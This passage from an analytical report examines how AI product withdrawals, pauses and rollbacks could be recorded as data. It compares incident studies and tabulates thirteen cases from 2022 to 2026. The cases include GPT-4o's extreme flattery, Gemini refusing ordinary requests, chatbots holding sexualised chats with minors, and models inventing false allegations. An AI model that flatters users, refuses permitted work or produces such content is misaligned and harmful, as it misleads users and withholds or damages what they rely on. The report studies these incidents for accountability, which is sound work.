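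*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. A language model found a reported response in about 6,900 of them and sorted the responses into categories. The category for withdrawing, disabling or limiting a system after a failure appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the entries with a response, depending on the database, or roughly 14% to 18% of all entries.

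Those figures contain errors in both directions. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article per entry, generally the first one the database linked to the incident. Journalists often write the first article before the company has acted, so the method will miss many later withdrawals. It can also attribute a withdrawal to the wrong product. An entry about ChatGPT falsely describing a Norwegian man as a murderer got the "restriction" label because the article mentioned that Apple had suspended its news summaries. Two entries about the news site CNET did not get the label, although its owner had paused AI-written articles.

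Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined 1,400 records from the AI Incident Database to find out what, if anything, had stopped the AI system in each case. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex coded the records separately, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules fixed in advance. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 records. The system was stopped in 241 of these, including 76 in which it was stopped by a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product.

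Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if it came after the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but he coded the case as "no stop". That makes sense in a study of whether anyone interrupts harm in progress, but it leaves out withdrawals that a dataset like this one should include.

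| Study | Records | Closest category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 | Content removed or product recalled | 11.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,060 | Product or feature discontinued | 4.4% |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | 6,893 with a reported response | System or its use restricted | 19.5–25.2% |
| Perez | 1,213 | Stopped by a private decision | 6.3% |

The shares differ mainly because the categories do, and none of them is the share of incidents that led to a withdrawal.

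### What companies' own records add

Release notes are the natural place to look for a rollback, but they can lack detail. OpenAI admitted that its notes on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o said too little about what had changed. Status pages are less useful because they report outages, and GPT-4o kept answering throughout the incident. System cards can fill gaps months later. For example, OpenAI used the GPT-5 system card to describe a prompt change it had made to the restored version of GPT-4o. News reports usually give the complaint and the company's action but seldom the number of people affected.

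Editors therefore need to combine sources. Wei and Heim describe this practice for collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States, where one central system supplies most reports and at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% from other sources. An editor recording an AI rollback could likewise take its date from release notes, the first complaint from social media and the cause from a system card.

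### What counts as one withdrawal

Each record should cover one developer's response to one fault in one product. If the developer acts several times, as xAI did with Grok, the record should list each action with its date. It should also link to any existing incident records, so that researchers can count both harms and withdrawals.

The inclusion rule given earlier for restrictions also works for the whole dataset. The model or feature must have been publicly available, the developer must have withdrawn something from a whole class of users or requests, and the reason must have been a fault or misuse. GPT-6.1 Astra fails the first condition because, according to a CBS News headline, OpenAI held off on releasing it.

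A harder case is the chatbot that the US government launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including the one that he won the 2020 election. It soon stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered. Users lost a class of answers, but the case stays out of the dataset for now because the known examples were accurate and there was no evident fault. A good dataset would publish such exclusions with the reasons, so that editors could add a case if new evidence emerged.

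Regulators order some withdrawals. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach exposed conversations and payment details. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy and restored it that spring after fixing several of the violations. A full dataset should include such cases but mark them as ordered, because they reflect the regulator's behavior as much as the developer's.

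### The fields

The GPT-4o rollback shows what a complete record would look like and which parts are hard to fill.

| Field | Entry for the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| Release date | 24–25 April 2025 |
| First known complaint | Within about a day |
| Who detected the fault | Users in public; OpenAI's monitoring the same weekend |
| Fault | Extreme flattery and agreement |
| Stated cause | Several training changes that together weakened the main reward signal |
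| Exposure | Unknown; at most 500 million weekly users, for two to five days |
| Known harm | None tied to this version |
| Action | Prompt edit, then rollback |
| Scope | Everyone using the default model in ChatGPT |
| Time to action | Four days from first release to the start of the rollback |
| Return date | None; OpenAI did not bring this version back |
| Evidence of a fix | No published test of the restored version |

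The dataset needs separate fields for the fault, the harm and the company's action. With a single "what happened" field, an editor recording the GPT-4o case would have to choose between a dangerous fault, no confirmed injury and a quick rollback, and each choice would give readers a different impression. Separate fields also let researchers study whether companies act faster when the harm is worse.

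Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's reporting template has an "end date" field for incidents but doesn't define it, so it could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For withdrawals, it is safest to record both when the action began and when it reached everyone. Sidhu and colleagues also want reporters to mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, which would keep a guess at exposure from being copied as fact.

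### Seven more cases

The sample also includes seven withdrawals from 2025 and 2026. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's AI summaries of phone notifications had turned its news alerts into false headlines, including one about a murder suspect shooting himself. Apple paused the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 and restored them in September. Because the feature was part of the phone's software, Apple had to release an update to pause it. Beta testers got the update on 16 January and everyone else could install it from 27 January, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for all its users in about a day.

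ChatGPT users who shared a conversation by link could tick a box to let search engines list it. OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025, a day after press reports that thousands of these chats, some very personal, were appearing in Google searches. Many users had probably not understood what the box did, and the model was not at fault. Removing the option did not clear the chats that search engines had already listed.

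In October 2025 OpenAI stopped its video app Sora from depicting Martin Luther King Jr., at the request of his estate, after users had made disrespectful videos of him. OpenAI called this a pause, but it was a restriction, because users could still make videos of other subjects, including other historical figures.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio at the end of the same month, a day after Senator Blackburn wrote to complain about the model's false allegations. As with Galactica, people who had downloaded the model could keep using it, and Google also kept it available to developers through its API.

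In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities, until it had a new version with parental controls. Journalists had reported months earlier that Meta's chatbots could hold sexualised conversations with minors. Meta gave the new version as its reason, so the dataset would need one field for the company's explanation and another for the likely cause.

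Meta also withdrew an AI feature from Instagram in July 2026. Lacsina's *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* attributes the decision to privacy concerns and criticism on social media. Campaign India's *Meta removes controversial AI feature within days of launch* reports that the company removed it within four days and admitted that it had "missed the mark". In the seventh case, Google withdrew an image generator from Google Earth the same month.

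### Thirteen withdrawals in one table

The table lists these seven cases with the six from earlier sections. It leaves out withdrawals that a court or regulator ordered. A feature counts as a takedown if the company removed it with no stated plan to restore it.

| Withdrawal | Fault | Known outcome | Action | Who raised it | Time from release | Time from complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, November 2022 | Invented facts | Blocked searches | Takedown | Scientists and other users | 2 days | Under 2 days |
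| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Strange replies in long chats | None documented | Restriction | Journalists and other users | 10 days | Days |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | Badly tuned safeguards | Offence and refused requests | Pause | Users | 3 weeks | 2 days |
| AI Overviews, May 2024 | Jokes repeated as fact | None documented | Restriction | Users | About 2 weeks | About a week |
| Apple news summaries, January 2025 | False headlines | False news sent to users | Pause | The BBC | 80 days | 34 days |
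| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Extreme flattery | None tied to this version | Rollback | Users and OpenAI | 4 days | About 3 days |
| ChatGPT's searchable chats, July 2025 | Confusing setting | Personal chats in search results | Takedown | Journalists | Unknown | 1 day |
| Sora videos of King, October 2025 | Weak safeguards | Disrespectful videos | Restriction | King's family | 16 days | Over a week |
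| Gemma in AI Studio, October 2025 | Invented facts | False allegations about a senator | Takedown | The senator | Months | 1 day |
| Grok's image tools, January 2026 | Weak safeguards | Sexualised images of real people | Restriction | Users and journalists | About 2 weeks | Over a week |
| Meta's AI characters for teenagers, January 2026 | Unsuitable conversations | Reported sexualised chats | Restriction | Journalists | Over a year | Months |
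| Instagram AI feature, July 2026 | Privacy | Unknown | Takedown | Users | Within 4 days | Within 4 days |
| Google Earth images, July 2026 | Weak safeguards | False pictures of real places | Takedown | Users | Days | Days |

In nine of the 13 cases, the developer acted within about a week of people complaining. The four slower cases were Apple's summaries, Sora's videos of King, Grok's image tools and Meta's AI characters, and two of those involved sexual content and children. Speed did not depend on harm alone, since Meta closed Galactica sooner than xAI limited Grok.

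Time from release varies much more, from two days to over a year, and it combines the delay in noticing a fault with the delay in acting on it. For Gemini's images of people, nearly all the delay was in noticing the fault. With Apple, well over a month passed before the BBC complained, and Apple took another 34 days to act.

Outsiders raised the problem in every case, although OpenAI's own monitoring may also have caught the flattery. This is much weaker evidence against companies' monitoring than it looks. These cases are in the table because they became news, and a fault that a developer found and fixed itself would rarely have made the news.

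The causes seem to change over time. In seven cases, all before November 2025, the system gave bad answers or pictures in response to fairly ordinary requests, or behaved oddly in conversation. The other six involve misuse, privacy or the protection of minors, and all date from July 2025 or later. Companies may have started to ship riskier image and video tools while their chatbots became more reliable. Or journalists may have lost interest in chatbots that get facts wrong. Thirteen hand-picked cases are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

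This sample shows that a company can withdraw a feature within days, that "pause" can mean several things, and that a fault can lie outside the model. It cannot show how often companies withdraw products or which company is the most careful, so the number of entries per company (four for Google, three each for Meta and OpenAI, and none for Anthropic) is not a safety ranking.

### Which withdrawals are missing

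Only one of the 13 cases is a rollback. Rollbacks may be rare, but they are also the easiest withdrawals to miss. Users notice when a button disappears, but when a developer restores an older model, they see only that the answers have changed. The GPT-4o rollback might have passed as another update if the model's flattery had not been crude enough to become a joke.

Press attention also distorts the sample. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that news reports cover lawsuits and fines more than engineering fixes, which companies usually keep internal. All 13 cases come from six large American companies, though many smaller and foreign developers also release models. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, wrote about features that companies had pulled within days of launch. A sample drawn from such articles would make withdrawals look faster than they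 are, because it would leave out features that companies dropped after a year.

Companies that publish more also look worse. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update fill most of the fields in its record, including the warnings that managers overruled, while the Instagram record is half empty. A reader who judged the two companies by the length of their entries would penalise OpenAI for explaining itself. Xiao and colleagues note that companies have no obligation to explain why they discontinued something, or to keep it discontinued, and that similar features sometimes reappear in another form. An editor should therefore treat an empty field as missing information, not as a sign that nothing went wrong.

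A developer that releases a model's weights but runs no public service may have nothing to withdraw, and so never appear in the dataset, however faulty its model is. Comparing withdrawals would make such developers look safer than companies that host their models, only because they have less to withdraw.

### Why a rate needs a count of releases

The most important missing number is how many models and features companies released without withdrawing them. OpenAI published part of that count for GPT-4o, which received five major updates in less than a year. If the April update was one of the five, OpenAI rolled back 20% of them.

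That is a real rate, but it is very uncertain. If the five updates were a random sample of OpenAI's work, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 0.5% to 72%. The rate also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI counted only major updates. If it had also made 15 smaller ones, including them would lower the rate to one in 20.

Comparing developers by their number of withdrawals can mislead if the number of releases is unknown. Suppose one developer releases five updates and withdraws one, while another releases 50 and withdraws two. The second has twice as many withdrawals, but its withdrawal rate is 4% rather than 20%. It may still have exposed more people to faulty models if its two bad updates had more users or stayed in service longer. A useful dataset would need the number of releases, how many users each had and how long each was in service, but developers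 publish very little of this.

### How consumer recalls became data

*RECALL-MM* (Bolanos, Ataei and colleagues, 2025) shows how much easier it is to build a dataset of recalls when official notices exist. The researchers started from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall database, which covers goods such as toys, furniture and appliances. They kept 6,874 recalls from 2000 to 2024 that they could download automatically and that had a picture of the product. These recalls covered more than 546 million items.

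The notices already gave the date, the number of items, the fault and the remedy, but not in categories that a computer could compare. Bolanos and colleagues used GPT-4o to do four things:

- rewrite the product names and fault descriptions without brand names;
- describe each product from its picture;
- assign each recall to a type of product, hazard and remedy from fixed lists;
- return the results in a set format, which a program then checked.

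Each record kept its original recall number, so anyone can find the notice. For example, the record for a strap for hanging kayaks gives the date (20 August 2014), the quantity (10,000), the fault (buckles that open unexpectedly) and the hazard (falling). Fixed categories can lose detail, however. The notice offered customers a refund or a replacement, but the remedy field allows only one option, so the record lists only "replace".

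To test the labels, three people each classified 100 items by product, hazard and remedy. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority view well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.82 and 0.91. When Perez had two newer systems code what had stopped each AI incident, the kappa between them was only 0.46. His question was harder, and he notes that kappa can understate agreement when most cases fall in one category, as they did in his data. Still, the gap suggests that the source matters at least as much as the labelling model. A recall notice states the hazard and the remedy, whereas a news story may not make clear whether the company withdrew anything.

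RECALL-MM would still be an incomplete template for recording AI withdrawals. Its example record has no fields for injuries, who found the fault or how long the manufacturer took to act, which are among the most useful facts about a withdrawal.

### A reporting duty that would produce comparable records

Much of the form for an AI report already exists. The European Commission's template asks when an incident started, when someone detected it and which version of the software was involved. What is missing is a duty that applies before anyone has been seriously hurt. A workable one might have four parts:

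1. A developer would file a short report within days of acting to reduce a danger from a released model, whether it calls the action a rollback, a pause or an update. Prompt edits would count.
2. The first report would give the version, the dates, the fault and the approximate number of users, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown.
3. A later report would add the cause, any known harm, and results from the same test on the faulty version and its replacement.
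4. Every few months the developer would file a list of everything it had released, with dates and rough numbers of users.

Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving the reports give each case a number, so that later filings link to the first, and that the reports be exportable in a machine-readable format.

If the first part required a report only when a developer acted, a developer could avoid filing by leaving the fault alone. The duty should therefore also apply once a developer has concluded that a released model is dangerous, just as a carmaker's deadline runs from its decision that a defect affects safety. The duty would also need a threshold, because developers adjust their models constantly and a regulator could not read a report on every change. A threshold based on danger would probably exclude Gemini's historical images, so researchers would still need news reports for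 less serious cases.

A reporting duty based on the fault would finally cover developers of downloadable models, who cannot recall copies but can report what is wrong with them. People still running the model would then have somewhere to learn about the fault.
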